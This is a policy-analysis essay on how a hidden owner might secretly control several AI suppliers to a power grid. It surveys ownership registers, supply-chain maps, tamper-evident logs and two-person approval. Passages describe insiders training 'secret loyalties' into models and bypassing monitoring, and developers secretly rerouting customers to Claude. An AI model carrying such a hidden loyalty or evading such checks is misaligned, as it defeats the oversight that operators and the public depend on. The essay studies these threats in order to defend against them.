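Someone who owns 5 per cent of two developers cannot order either one to do anything, let alone secretly. Even Amazon, which has the largest outside stake in Anthropic, has almost no votes there. Small stakes in both Anthropic and OpenAI therefore do not support the catastrophic argument, because that argument requires control.

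A person who can choose the managers of both companies is in a much stronger position. Banerjee points out that senior executives and technical leads have direct access to the systems that train models and can bypass security and monitoring. A hidden controller might therefore need only a few loyal people at each company. This reply is based on reasoning about how such companies work, because no owner of an AI developer is known to have done this.

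Withholding service is an exception, because a supplier of computing power such as SpaceX can do it without any votes. But Anthropic can prepare for a cancellation because it signed the contracts with SpaceX, whereas the grid operator cannot prepare for a connection it does not know about.

### The price of being caught

An owner who caused a blackout would risk losing both companies and going to prison. *AI Integrity* (2026) lists criminal prosecution as the likely consequence for an insider caught tampering with a model. Few people would take that risk to win a contract. Banerjee wants to strengthen this deterrent by making detection likely enough, and punishment severe enough, that a rational person would not try.

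States have less to fear. The same list says they face diplomatic costs and possible sanctions, and the aftermath of Crypto AG's exposure suggests that even these can be bearable. Switzerland suspended the general export licences of the successor companies, and in July 2020 one of them, Crypto International, dismissed its entire staff, none of whom worked for the CIA or the BND. But this is a single case, and it involved spying. A state that blacked out another country's cities could expect a much harsher response.

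The threat of punishment also deters the owner only if someone will be left to carry it out. A person using AI to seize a government may expect to control the courts afterwards, and a state about to start a war has already accepted that its enemy will retaliate. Nobody can test this argument on past cases of AI, but it suggests a hidden controller would do nothing unusual until the stakes were very high. If so, years of good service from A and B would be poor evidence that they were safe.

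### Open control may be the larger danger

A company that openly runs most of a country's critical systems can withhold service or steer decisions without using nominees or secret instructions. A government may have the legal power to order its own developers to cooperate. Banerjee thinks it more likely than not that one company will pull ahead of all the others as AI speeds up AI research. Buyers would then have no comparable model to check that company's model against, no matter who owned the other companies.

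Kwon and colleagues reply that governance, market pressure and public scrutiny may be able to deal with open loyalties, whereas a secret loyalty is meant to escape all three. That is a good reason to study secret loyalties separately, since people can't object to an arrangement they don't know about. But open control can still be unsafe, because a town that knows who runs its only electricity system may have no alternative to it.

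On present evidence, the objection is right that open dependence on shared suppliers is the more likely danger. Several critical services already depend openly on the same few suppliers, and nobody has found a secret controller behind two leading developers. A grid operator with a limited budget should therefore first pay for trained staff and manual controls, which would help whether a hidden controller or a known supplier cut off its AI. Tracing the owners of A and B would help only against a hidden controller, but it could reveal the connection before anyone used it.

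## Rules that require companies to name their owners

If A and B each had to name the person who ultimately owns or controls it in a public register, and did so truthfully, the grid operator could find the connection in minutes. Many governments keep registers of these people, known as beneficial owners, mainly to fight money laundering. Rules differ on which companies must file, how carefully entries are checked and who may read them, so an owner may be easy to find in one country but hidden in another.

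### How an ownership register works

The company itself usually has to find out who its beneficial owners are, report their names and some personal details to a government registry, and update the entry when something changes. UK companies have had to do this since 2016, according to Gowling WLG's *Understanding ECCTA compulsory identity verification for PSCs*. British law calls the owners "people with significant control".

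Registers commonly combine a percentage test, usually 25 per cent of the shares or votes, with a control test, which covers people who own few shares or none. *Understanding identity verification for people with significant control (PSCs)* (2026), a guide from the UK's company registry, Companies House, includes anyone who can appoint or remove directors or who otherwise influences key decisions. It gives the example of a relative who no longer runs the family business but still approves its major financial decisions.

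Chains of companies complicate the percentage test. UK law follows a chain as long as the person has a majority at every link, so it would catch the owner with three layers of 51 per cent stakes. A new EU regulation, which applies from July 2027, multiplies the percentages instead, so only its separate control test would catch this person. But multiplication can catch owners whom UK law might miss. Someone who owns 40 per cent of a holding company that owns all of A has 40 per cent of A by multiplication, but UK law would not count the holding company's shares as theirs without other evidence of control.

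Registries also differ in what they verify. Checking that a form is complete is easy, checking that the person named on it exists is harder, and finding out whether that person holds the shares for someone else is hardest. Most registries therefore rely on penalties to deter false filings. In the UK, the most serious false filings can lead to two years in prison.

### Four nominees with 24 per cent each

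Suppose someone gives four friends the money to buy 24 per cent each of a company, and the friends privately agree to vote as this person instructs and to hand over any dividends. That person controls 96 per cent of the company, but no shareholder reaches the 25 per cent threshold. A company secretary who looked only at the list of shareholders would report that the company had no beneficial owner.

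That report would be legally wrong, because UK rules treat shares held by a nominee as belonging to the person the nominee acts for. The correct entry is one person with 96 per cent. But the company can add up the four holdings only if somebody admits to the agreements. If all four friends insist that they invested their own money, the registry has no easy way to tell them apart from four genuine investors.

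A lower threshold forces the hidden owner to recruit more people.

| Threshold for reporting | Each nominee's holding | Nominees needed for a majority | Nominees needed for 96% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 24% | 3 | 4 |
| 10% | 9.6% | 6 | 10 |
| 5% | 4.8% | 11 | 20 |

A lower disclosure threshold forces a hidden owner to split the same stake among more nominees. Each extra nominee might reveal the arrangement, ask for more money, or die and leave the shares to relatives who know nothing about it. But a lower threshold also covers many ordinary investors, which gives the authorities more names to check.

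The owner of A and B doesn't need this trick. B has only two shareholders, so at least one of them must own half or more, and B would have to file. The obvious way to file falsely is to name the lawyer and the engineer as the owners. That might reassure the operator more than a blank form would, although it would be less accurate.

### What the United States repealed

Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act in January 2021, over President Trump's veto. From January 2024, the act required small companies to report their beneficial owners to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a part of the Treasury. Bisanz, Resnikoff and colleagues write in *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons* that about 32 million companies had to file. FinCEN's database of these reports was never public. Law enforcement could use it, and banks could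 if the customer agreed, but a grid operator, for example, could not have searched it.

The Treasury stopped enforcing the duty against US companies in March 2025 and made the change permanent with a final rule that took effect on 14 August 2026. The rule exempts every company formed in the United States, whatever its size or ownership. About 20,000 foreign companies must still file, roughly one in 1,600 of the companies originally covered.

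Those foreign companies have to name only their foreign owners, so an American who controls a foreign AI supplier need not be named. A foreigner who wants to stay hidden can form the supplier in Delaware, because companies created in the United States are exempt. According to McDermott's *FinCEN narrows beneficial ownership information reporting requirements* (2026), a foreign investment fund has to report at most one person, the foreigner with the most authority over its strategy.

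FinCEN will also delete the information it already holds on US companies and US citizens. It plans to clear this information from the database only once, and does not expect to remove details in filings it receives after 10 February 2027.

In the U.S. Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent defended the rule as relief for millions of law-abiding business owners that would not compromise national security. On 27 October, 20 states and the District of Columbia sued to overturn it. They argue that FinCEN has in effect rewritten the act to exempt nearly everyone Congress meant to cover, and that the deletion would break federal record-keeping rules (Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN’s Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule*). The act does let the Treasury exempt a class of companies whose reports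 would not serve the public interest or be highly useful against crime. But this class contains more than 99.9 per cent of the companies that had to file, which makes the exemption harder for the Treasury to defend.

The act itself is still in force. A federal appeals court held in December 2025 that it was constitutional on its face (Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies*), and the Supreme Court declined to hear two challenges in October 2026 (MLex's *Corporate Transparency Act cases declined by US Supreme Court*). The National Small Business Association wanted the Supreme Court to strike the act down so that no future administration could apply it to US companies again (Law360's *Corp. Transparency Law Unconstitutional, Justices Told*). A later Treasury could try to restore the duty with a new rule, but companies might have to resubmit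 the deleted information.

The repeal changed almost nothing for the leading AI developers, because the original act already exempted large operating companies, meaning those with more than 20 full-time employees in the United States, more than $5 million in US sales and a physical office there. OpenAI and Anthropic easily met all three criteria. The repeal did end the disclosure requirement for smaller developers. A ten-person company that fine-tunes a model for utilities, for example, would previously have had to name its owner to FinCEN, at least until it had more than 20 employees.

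When a company opens an account, its bank must still record the beneficial owners. Since February 2026, FinCEN has let banks skip this step for later accounts unless they have reason to doubt the earlier information or their own risk rules call for a new check. A's bank may therefore hold a name that the grid operator has never seen. As a condition of the contract, the operator could require A to hand over a copy of what it told the bank. Lying to the bank would be dangerous for A, as Huawei's conviction for bank fraud suggests.

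### Identity checks in the UK

Anyone can search the UK register for free. For years, the main complaint was that people could file almost anything in it. Since 18 November 2025, directors and people with significant control have had to prove their identity through a government website or an authorised agent, such as an accountant.

A year later, around 90 per cent of live companies had complied, according to Companies House's *Identity verification is making the UK's company register more trustworthy* (2026). Salvador (2026), in *Companies House starts targeted enforcement as identity checks reach 12 million appointments*, put the exact figure for 11 November at 88.1 per cent, with another 11.4 per cent on the way to compliance or enforcement. The checks led to more than 75,000 corrections of personal data and revealed 14,000 wrong addresses for people with significant control.

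By the end of June 2026, only 42 per cent of company owners ("people with significant control") had confirmed a verified identity, compared with 55 per cent of directors (Geary, *Millions of directors still unverified*, 2026). The first prosecutions followed in September (Insolvency Service, *Directors warned to verify identities with Companies House*, 2026). Companies House wants every company to be compliant or facing action by the end of March 2027. It has postponed similar checks on people who file documents for companies until at least November 2026 (Knights, *Companies House extends the deadline for compulsory ID checks*).

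These checks would confirm that the lawyer who appears as B's owner exists and is who he claims to be, but they wouldn't reveal that he takes instructions from the hidden owner. They still make hiding harder, because the hidden owner could have invented a lawyer before November 2025 and now needs a real one who is willing to risk prosecution.

### The European Union after the 2022 judgment

A 2018 directive required EU countries to open their registers of company owners to the general public. The EU's Court of Justice struck down that requirement on 22 November 2022, in two cases from Luxembourg. It held that public access seriously interfered with owners' rights to privacy and data protection, and went further than was strictly necessary to fight money laundering. Several countries, including Luxembourg and the Netherlands, closed their registers to the public within days.

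The court accepted that journalists and campaigners against financial crime have a legitimate interest in the information. A 2024 directive builds on this idea and gives governments until 10 July 2026 to put its access rules into national law. Those with a legitimate interest include researchers, public bodies checking the bidders for a contract, and companies about to do business with the firm in question.

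A publicly owned grid operator could probably use the route for public contracts. A private operator would have a weaker case, because the directive covers business partners who want to avoid links to money laundering or terrorist financing, which is a different reason from worrying that two AI suppliers might fail together.

The EU regulation that applies from 10 July 2027 will also set the threshold at 25 per cent or more in every member country. The European Commission can lower it for riskier types of company, normally to 15 per cent.

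### New York's rule for AI developers

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, includes an ownership rule specifically for AI companies. The state opened its registration portal on 10 November, and a week later the attorney general announced a unit to enforce the act (EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026)).

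Under Section 1428 of New York's General Business Law, a large frontier developer may not develop or operate a frontier model in the state without a current ownership statement. A privately held developer must list everyone who beneficially owns 5 per cent or more, or did so in the previous five years. If the developer or its ultimate parent is publicly traded, the list covers only owners of 50 per cent or more.

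OpenAI is private, and its list should include Microsoft and SoftBank, as well as Amazon if it invests all the money it has promised. Anthropic listed its shares six weeks before the act takes effect, so Amazon's and Google's stakes fall well below the act's threshold. The founders' 50.1 per cent of the general vote carries no claim on profits, so it is unclear whether the state will treat it as a 50 per cent "interest".

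The statute also requires only the names of "persons or entities", so a developer could comply by naming a fund without naming the people behind it. The state must publish a list of the developers that have filed, without their contact details, but the wording doesn't make clear whether that list will include the owners' names.

The fine for a missing or false statement is $1,000 a day. Anthropic earned roughly that much every second in the first half of 2026. The attorney general can ask a court for more, up to $1 million for a first failure to submit a required document, according to the bill published by the New York State Senate. The larger weakness for a grid operator is that the duty applies only to the biggest developers, so it is unlikely to cover someone who sells a fine-tuned model to three utilities.

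### Securities, merger, defence and export rules

Several US laws with other purposes also make companies disclose their owners, or make somebody else look for them.

| Rule | Ownership that triggers it | Does it count non-voting shares? | Who sees the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securities filings | More than 5% of a class of a listed company's voting shares | No | Anyone |
| Merger notification form | 5% or more of the votes in a company involved in a large deal | Generally not | The antitrust agencies |
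| Defence security form | 5% or more of any class of shares, foreign holders only | Yes | The government |
| Export rule for affiliates (suspended) | 50% or more, held by companies on a restricted list | It depends on ownership, not votes | No filing; the exporter must find out |

Securities law defines "beneficial owner" more loosely than money-laundering law, as anyone, including a company, who can decide how shares vote or when to sell them. Investors who act together must add up their holdings, so the rule, like an ownership register, depends on honest reporting. Non-voting shares don't count, so Amazon and Google can together own more than a quarter of Anthropic without filing a beneficial ownership report. New York requires little of listed companies, perhaps because it assumes securities filings already cover them, but neither rule covers these two stakes, which became public through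 Anthropic's prospectus.

Companies have to file the merger form with the antitrust agencies only when a deal is large enough, and the agencies must keep the form confidential. Someone who sets up small suppliers instead of buying large ones will probably never have to file one.

The questions on the defence form, SF 328, come closest to those a grid operator should ask. A US company must complete the form before it can do classified work, declaring foreign shareholders, foreign loans, large foreign customers, and directors who also hold posts at foreign companies. It must also disclose whether nominees, or other arrangements that conceal the real owner, hold 10 per cent or more of its votes. But the form is designed to find foreign influence, so an American who controlled both A and B could answer every question truthfully without raising concern.

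Export controls make the seller responsible for finding out who owns a customer. In September 2025 the Commerce Department extended its restrictions on listed companies, such as Huawei, to any business they own at least half of. The rule covers direct and indirect stakes and adds together the stakes of several listed owners, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS issues one year suspension of new Affiliates Rule*. Three listed companies with 20 per cent each would trigger it. Fenwick's *BIS suspends Affiliates Rule* points out that this was hard on exporters without ready access to ownership data.

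The department suspended the rule in November 2025, after trade talks with China. The suspension now runs until 10 January 2027 (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates*, 2026). Even if the rule were in force, it would miss an owner who held 49 per cent in their own name and the rest through a nominee.

A newer export rule restricts who can rent advanced chips. Since 19 November 2026, certain data centres with these chips have needed a licence to provide significant computing power to companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A cloud company that rents chips to a small developer now has to ask who is at the top of the developer's ownership chain. But because the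 rule depends on where the parent company is headquartered, it may not expose an individual who controls a developer through nominees rather than a parent company.

### What researchers have found in registers

Nobody knows what share of hidden owners a register exposes, because measuring it would require a full list of hidden owners. Researchers have instead looked for entries that are missing or implausible.

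*The Companies We Keep* (Global Witness, 2018) found that more than 335,000 companies on the UK register had declared that they had no beneficial owner, and that five people were listed as the owners of over 6,000 companies between them. The declarations may often have been true, since a company with five equal shareholders has nobody above the 25 per cent threshold. The five listed owners are more suspicious, because few real owners have a thousand companies each. Outsiders could notice this pattern because the register was open, but they could not learn from it who was behind the companies.

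*Catch Me If You Can* (Advani, Poux, Powell-Smith and Summers, 2023) studied a separate UK register for overseas companies that own property. For 109,000 of 152,000 properties, or 71 per cent, information about the owner was missing or closed to the public. Much of this was legal, because the register did not publish details of trusts, so stricter enforcement alone would have left most of the information unavailable.

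Agents also have a poor record of verifying identity. For *Global Shell Games* (2012), Findley, Nielson and Sharman posed as customers and sent more than 7,400 emails to company-formation firms in 182 countries. In nearly half of the replies, the firms did not ask for proper identification, and in 22 per cent they asked for none. These results predate the UK's rules for authorised agents, but they are a reason to check the agents too.

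Slovakia has had more success with a register for suppliers to the state. Since 2017, a company that wants a sizeable public contract has had to name its beneficial owners publicly. A lawyer, notary, bank, auditor or tax adviser must verify the names and can share liability for a false entry. In 2018 the anti-corruption group Transparency International found Andrej Babiš, then the Czech prime minister, listed in the register as a beneficial owner of Agrofert, a conglomerate he had placed in trusts the year before. The case shows that a buyer can learn who is behind a trust by making disclosure a condition of payment, but it is weak evidence that this method would expose an unknown owner, because Babiš's connection with Agrofert was already well known.

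### Privacy and cost

Publishing people's names and wealth can expose them to blackmail, harassment or kidnapping, and most owners in any register have done nothing wrong. Registers can reduce the danger by withholding home addresses and exact dates of birth, and by hiding the entries of people under threat. The EU court still ruled that open access went too far.

The cost objection is strongest against a rule that covers every company. In 2022 FinCEN estimated that the original US duty would cost companies $22.7 billion in the first year and $5.6 billion a year after that. A typical small business would have paid about $85 at the start, and a company with a complicated structure about $2,600. Companies House cites an estimate that verified identities are worth an extra £210 million to £400 million a year to users of the UK register, but that figure measures benefits in a different country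 and can't be compared directly with the US costs.

A rule for companies that supply AI to critical systems would be far cheaper. If it covered a thousand companies, all with complicated ownership, it would cost about $2.6 million in the first year, based on FinCEN's figures. It could also protect privacy by keeping the owners' names from the public.

It would be a mistake for developers to name their owners only to their buyers. If developer A supplies the power grid and developer B supplies the water company, each buyer would see one name and have nothing to compare it with. Some authority needs to hold both filings and check them for shared owners.

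### What the grid operator would find

Suppose A, B and C are all UK companies. If everyone files truthfully, the same name appears for A and B, and the operator sees the problem before it signs.

If the nominees lie, the register names the lawyer and the engineer for B, and perhaps the manager of the investment company for A, all with verified identities. The operator could still ask a retired engineer where he found the money to start an AI company. It could also compare addresses, filing dates and agents, which helped researchers trace the VPN families. The false entries would be crimes, so investigators could offer a nominee leniency in exchange for the owner's name.

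If A and B were Delaware companies, the operator would have no federal filing to check and would need to ask about ownership in its contracts. It could require each supplier to name its beneficial owner, confirm that nobody holds its shares on someone else's behalf, and agree that a false answer ends the contract.

An ownership register would not connect B with C, even if every entry were true, because C's owner would appear under their own name and a model licence is not a shareholding. An operator that learned that A and B share an owner might drop A and keep B and C, which share a model. Dropping B would be better because A and C have different owners and different models, although A's owner also controlled the company that trained C's base model. The operator could not tell from the register which choice was better.

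## Tracking suppliers and access to models

A map of who supplies whom might show that C's model came from B, which an ownership register cannot do. To catch the owner of A and B using both companies at once, the grid operator would need a separate record of who can read or change the suppliers' models and when they did so.

### A supply map made from public documents

Cen and colleagues mapped the AI supply chain from public documents with very little human reading. A program searches for the name of each of the 36 starting developers together with words such as "partnership", "investment" or "licensing". A language model then reads each page twice and lists the relationships. Each entry gives the two organisations, the type and direction of the link, whether the deal is established or only proposed, and the supporting passage.

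This produced 100,079 entries. Cen and colleagues then merged different names for the same company, removed links that consisted only of competition or public statements, and left out organisations with fewer than three entries. That left 4,520 organisations and 37,472 links, although a link that appears in ten months counts ten times.

The researchers checked 50 random entries by hand. They confirmed 45, could not check four because of problems such as deleted pages, and found one that wrongly listed an established deal as proposed. One error in 46 is a good result, but the sample is so small that the true error rate could be as high as about one in ten. The check also covers only links in the dataset, so it does not measure how many are missing.

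Google has the most established links, with 1,345, followed by Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. These five rank highest partly because they were all among the method's 36 starting points. A different ranking places suppliers above their customers, with the chip manufacturer TSMC at the top and US federal agencies and the US military near the bottom.

To look for chokepoints, Cen and colleagues grouped organisations that have many of the same partners, then counted how many partners each organisation had in other groups. Google had 574 and OpenAI 496. In the part of the network that concerns models, OpenAI had the most, with 213. A failure at one of these organisations could spread widely, but the count does not measure how easily customers could switch, so a small company with two customers that cannot operate without it would have a low count.

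The map also contains loops. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi. G42 helped to found the investment firm MGX, which invested in OpenAI. OpenAI has committed to buy $250 billion of cloud services from Microsoft. The map lets an analyst examine these four relationships together, when they might otherwise appear only in separate news stories. The data does not establish that Microsoft's money passed through the whole loop and returned to it, or that anyone controls the whole loop.

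### Following the links upstream from the grid

Suppose the operator had a complete map. It could start at each of its three suppliers and list everyone above them.

| Supplier | Its direct suppliers | Suppliers one step further up |
|---|---|---|
| A | Cloud company X | Chip maker Z |
| B | Cloud company Y | Chip maker Z |
| C | B (for the model) and chip maker Z | Cloud company Y, through B |

B appears above C, so the operator would know that the two systems share a model. Chip maker Z appears above all three, but its failure would be less urgent. If Z went out of business, the chips already in use would keep working, and the suppliers would have time to find replacements. Cloud company Y appears above B and C, but C runs the model on its own machines and could continue without Y. The operator therefore has to ask what would happen if each shared supplier failed, and how soon.

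The real map would probably miss the link between B and C. Neither is among the 36 developers, so the search would find B's press release about C only if the text also mentioned one of those developers. Even then, the language model would process the page twice and produce only two entries for C, which needs three to stay in the filtered network. This threshold removes mistakes but also small suppliers, though the researchers publish the unfiltered data too.

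Private deals, such as a licence that B and C never announced, are a bigger gap because there is no document for any search method to find.

### What European banks must report

The European Union closes part of this gap for finance by requiring buyers to report their suppliers. Under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, banks, insurers and other financial firms must keep a register of all their contracts for information and communications technology and make it available to their supervisors. For services that support critical or important functions, they must also list the subcontractors whose failure would disrupt the service and their positions in the supply chain. They must report this even if two suppliers have a confidentiality clause between them.

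If a bank used C's product for payments and C paid to use a model on B's servers, B should appear in the bank's register. If C had instead downloaded B's open weights without a contract, B would not be providing a service to C and might not appear. The register also identifies a supplier's ultimate parent, but this means a company, so A's entry could stop at the investment company and leave out the person who instructs it.

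Supervisors can learn more from these registers combined than any bank can from its own. The EU's three financial supervisors collected them as the first step in deciding which suppliers are critical, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). On 18 November 2025, they published a list of 19 critical suppliers. According to PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers*, they considered each company's importance to the financial system, how easily customers could replace it, how concentrated the market was and how much it supplied. The list includes Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Oracle, SAP and Deutsche Telekom.

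The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) covers AI models, at least when a company sells them as a service. RegTech Analyst's *Who are critical ICT third-party providers under DORA?* describes an ICT provider as any outside company that supplies services such as cloud computing, software or data analysis. However, only providers designated as critical come under direct EU oversight, and Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025) describes the 19 designated providers as cloud, data-centre, network and financial-technology companies. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was among them. A bank that buys Claude through Amazon's cloud therefore has a designated cloud provider in its supply chain, but Claude's developer is not designated.

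Electricity companies do not report under DORA. A similar register for critical systems would probably show that C relies on B, and might show that the grid and the regional water company both depend on B, but it would not identify the owner of A and B.

### Who can open or change a model

That owner still has to act through people who can reach the two companies' systems, and their actions leave traces. Four kinds of access matter most.

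| Access | What a hidden owner could do with it | What a log should record |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the weights | Copy one supplier's model to the other | Who copied them, when, to which machine, and how much data left |
| Changing a training run | Train in a secret loyalty | Who started the run, the data and every change to it, and saved versions of the model |
| Reading customer data | Combine what different customers have revealed | Who opened which customer's records, and for what reason |
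| Changing a live system | Replace the model, alter its instructions or switch it off | Who approved the change, what tests they ran, and which version went live |

For live systems, *AI Integrity* recommends regular checks with a hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a file. Changing even one weight produces a different code, so a supplier can compare the hash of the running model with that of the approved version. The same check should cover the model's standing instructions, since an attacker could alter those instead of the weights. A matching hash proves only that nobody has replaced the approved model, so the check would still pass if A's owner had arranged for a secret loyalty before the approval.

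Training is harder to monitor because the weights change constantly, so there is no fixed hash to compare. A developer could save the whole model at every step, but a model as large as Kimi K3 takes up 1.56 terabytes, so saving it at 100,000 steps would take 156,000 terabytes. An auditor also cannot just repeat the training and compare the results, because training normally involves some randomness.

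### Who should keep the log

A log is weak evidence if the company under suspicion can edit it. Storage that allows each entry to be written only once helps, as *AI Integrity* suggests, but the company still owns the storage. A hash chain adds a check that an outsider can make. Each entry gets a hash calculated from its own text and from the previous entry's hash:

h_n = H(entry_n, h_{n−1})

If A altered Tuesday's entry, Tuesday's hash and every later one would change. A could recalculate them all and present a chain that looked valid. But if A had sent its latest hash to the grid operator every night, the new chain would not match the hashes the operator held. The operator would not need to read the log, so A could keep its business private until an investigator had reason to look.

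This method protects existing entries but does nothing about actions that A never recorded. Automatic records from the machines that carry out each action are therefore better evidence than forms filled in by staff. An investigator could also compare A's log with records held by others, such as bills from A's cloud provider or the operator's record of when the service changed.

### Distillation through false accounts

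Anthropic's records from 2026 provide an example of a supplier tracing many suspect customer accounts to one party. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so developers there reach it through proxy services, which open accounts under false identities and resell the access. The developers can then train their own models on Claude's answers.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) reports that three Chinese developers (DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax) made more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June, the company accused operators linked to Alibaba of extracting 28 million responses (Ofonagoro, *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*, 2026). Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers seven developers and gives totals for five.

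| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

The totals cover periods of different lengths, so daily averages, calculated here from the totals, are a better comparison. DeepSeek's daily average was higher than Moonshot's over the periods counted. Alibaba's average is consistent with its reported peak of nearly 3 million exchanges a day. Alibaba's total is far above the 28 million responses in the June accusation. Only the later count includes July, but that cannot explain the whole gap, since 31 days at the peak rate would add at most about 93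 million exchanges. Anthropic may have traced more of the earlier exchanges to Alibaba after June.

A limit on requests per account would have caught little of this. In one ten-day period, Moonshot sent almost 300,000 requests through a network of 5,380 accounts. If it spread them evenly, each account made under six requests a day, fewer than many ordinary customers make. Anthropic saw the pattern only when it looked at the accounts together.

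In February, Anthropic described several such patterns. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent near-identical requests at coordinated times. Technical details attached to Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of its senior staff. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. In some cases, other companies had seen the same behaviour on their own platforms.

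### Kimi customers who were using Claude

Anthropic found that Moonshot had forwarded some of its customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as coming from its own Kimi model. DeepSeek did the same to selected customers. This is the most important finding for a buyer of several AI systems, because anyone who had bought Kimi and Claude to check each other's work could have received both answers from Claude. A map of announced deals would not have revealed this, since Anthropic had no such deal with either company.

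According to the same report, MiniMax set up a shell company to run its own proxy service. The shell company does not disclose who owns it, and it sells access only to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. If this is right, an AI developer has hidden its ownership of another AI business, though that business is a reseller and not a second developer. Anthropic has not published the evidence linking MiniMax to the shell company.

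Anthropic competes with all these companies and used the February findings to argue for restricting chip exports to China, which is a reason to look for support from other sources. The US government has made similar accusations in a joint advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). Five of the six companies it lists are also in Anthropic's September report. The advisory also covers OpenAI's, Google's and xAI's models, though it may rest partly on what the American companies told the agencies. It wrongly dates DeepSeek's distillation of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to between late 2024 and mid-2025, before those models came out in August and September 2025.

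None of the three developers accused in February had replied publicly when TechInformed reported the story, but their silence is not an admission. People also disagree about how much of this is wrong, and Fortune (2026) placed the accusations within a long debate over where standard practice becomes fraud. Anthropic itself accepts that distillation is a legitimate method and that developers routinely use it on their own models. The debate matters less for the rerouted customers, who did not get the model they had chosen.

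### What a shared trace proves

Companies can look connected because they use the same service. When Anthropic banned one pool of accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba moved to another, where some accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. The three companies were probably separate customers of the same proxy network, which is also Anthropic's explanation. An analyst who assumed that each account served only one party would have wrongly concluded that a single organisation was behind all three.

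How much a trace proves depends on how often unrelated companies share it. Suppose one pair of suppliers in a thousand has a hidden common controller, and that A and B turn out to use the same office internet address. If half of commonly controlled pairs share an address, but so do 2 per cent of unrelated pairs because they rent desks in the same building, then the probability of common control is

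(0.001 × 0.5) / (0.001 × 0.5 + 0.999 × 0.02) = 0.024

or about 2.4 per cent. Now suppose instead that the same person's security key opened the systems that install updates at both companies. If this happens in 30 per cent of commonly controlled pairs and in one unrelated pair in 100,000, the probability is about 97 per cent. These are invented figures, and the second result would fall sharply if A and B had simply hired the same IT contractor. The operator should therefore ask about contractors before accusing anyone.

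A's log and B's log would each show an authorised person installing an approved update, so neither would look odd by itself. Somebody has to compare the two. The US agencies recommend making such comparisons across developers, cloud companies and the services that resell access, because the distillers had deliberately spread their activity over all of them. *AI Integrity* proposes a national centre where AI developers and security agencies could exchange such warnings.

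### Identity checks on cloud customers

A cloud company could make false accounts harder to open by verifying who its customers are, as banks do. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and their beneficial owners. The proposal was not binding, and it left out American customers, so an American behind A and B could have ignored it. The export rule on rented chips that took effect in November 2026 is binding but narrower, because it concerns where a customer's ultimate parent has its headquarters.

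Better checks would stop some distillers, because a disposable email address and a virtual payment card would no longer be enough to open an account. But the proxy services also use access keys stolen from real companies, and those companies would pass any identity check. A nominee such as B's lawyer would also pass, just as he would pass the UK register's checks.

Some developers check particular groups of customers more closely. Anthropic tightened verification for education, security research and startup accounts, the types fraudsters had exploited most often. The extra checks slow down honest customers, and a student without the right documents may lose access altogether.

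### Barriers between investors and developers

An information barrier is meant to keep information from people who might misuse it. Investors and cloud partners often have a contractual right to a developer's figures. A barrier could let a cloud company's data-centre planners see how much computing power the developer will need next year, while keeping this from colleagues who sell a competing model. A useful log would record each document that crosses the barrier and everyone who opens it.

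Under strict US defence rules, if a foreign company owns an American contractor that does classified work, the government can require the owner to hand its voting rights to American citizens with security clearance. The contractor must also control visits and electronic messages between itself and its owner. The owner keeps the profits but loses most of its control over the contractor and has no access to classified information.

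Such barriers are weaker in ordinary business. An engineer who changes teams still knows what they learned on the first one, and the cloud company's chief executive oversees both teams. Nobody would build a barrier between A and B anyway, because nobody knows that the two need to be separated.

### Two people for every change

*AI Integrity* recommends that a new model go live only after several people have approved it and someone independent has confirmed that the running version is the approved one. This works well against a single dishonest employee. If one engineer in a hundred would approve a harmful change, and the company picks two independently, both would approve it in one case in 10,000.

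A hidden owner can defeat the rule by choosing both approvers, or by choosing the manager who assigns them. The grid operator could prevent this by holding one of the two approvals. A would prepare an update and send its hash, the operator's engineers would test the new version, and A could install it only after they approved it. The owner then could not change the system overnight without the operator's help.

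Testing by the operator would delay updates. If A found a serious fault on a Sunday evening, the correction would have to wait until the operator could test it. Suppliers that update a model several times a day could not work this way. An operator might accept slower updates for a system that opens and closes switches but not for one that drafts its letters.

A developer can limit the damage one insider could do by dividing its data filters among several teams to keep any one employee from understanding them all. *AI Integrity* warns that this can also make the filters worse and give unusual power to the few people who see all of them.

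### Watching people and storing the results

Monitoring strong enough to expose a hidden owner also exposes many other people's activity. Anthropic's report describes what some of Moonshot's customers were doing. One, probably linked to the Chinese military, wanted an analysis of footage of a single person from hundreds of surveillance cameras. Another, an engineer at a state-owned company, had revealed working passwords. These people had chosen to use Kimi, but Anthropic examined their work while investigating someone else. Anthropic may have had good reason to look, but a log of customer requests can be as sensitive as the customers' own files.

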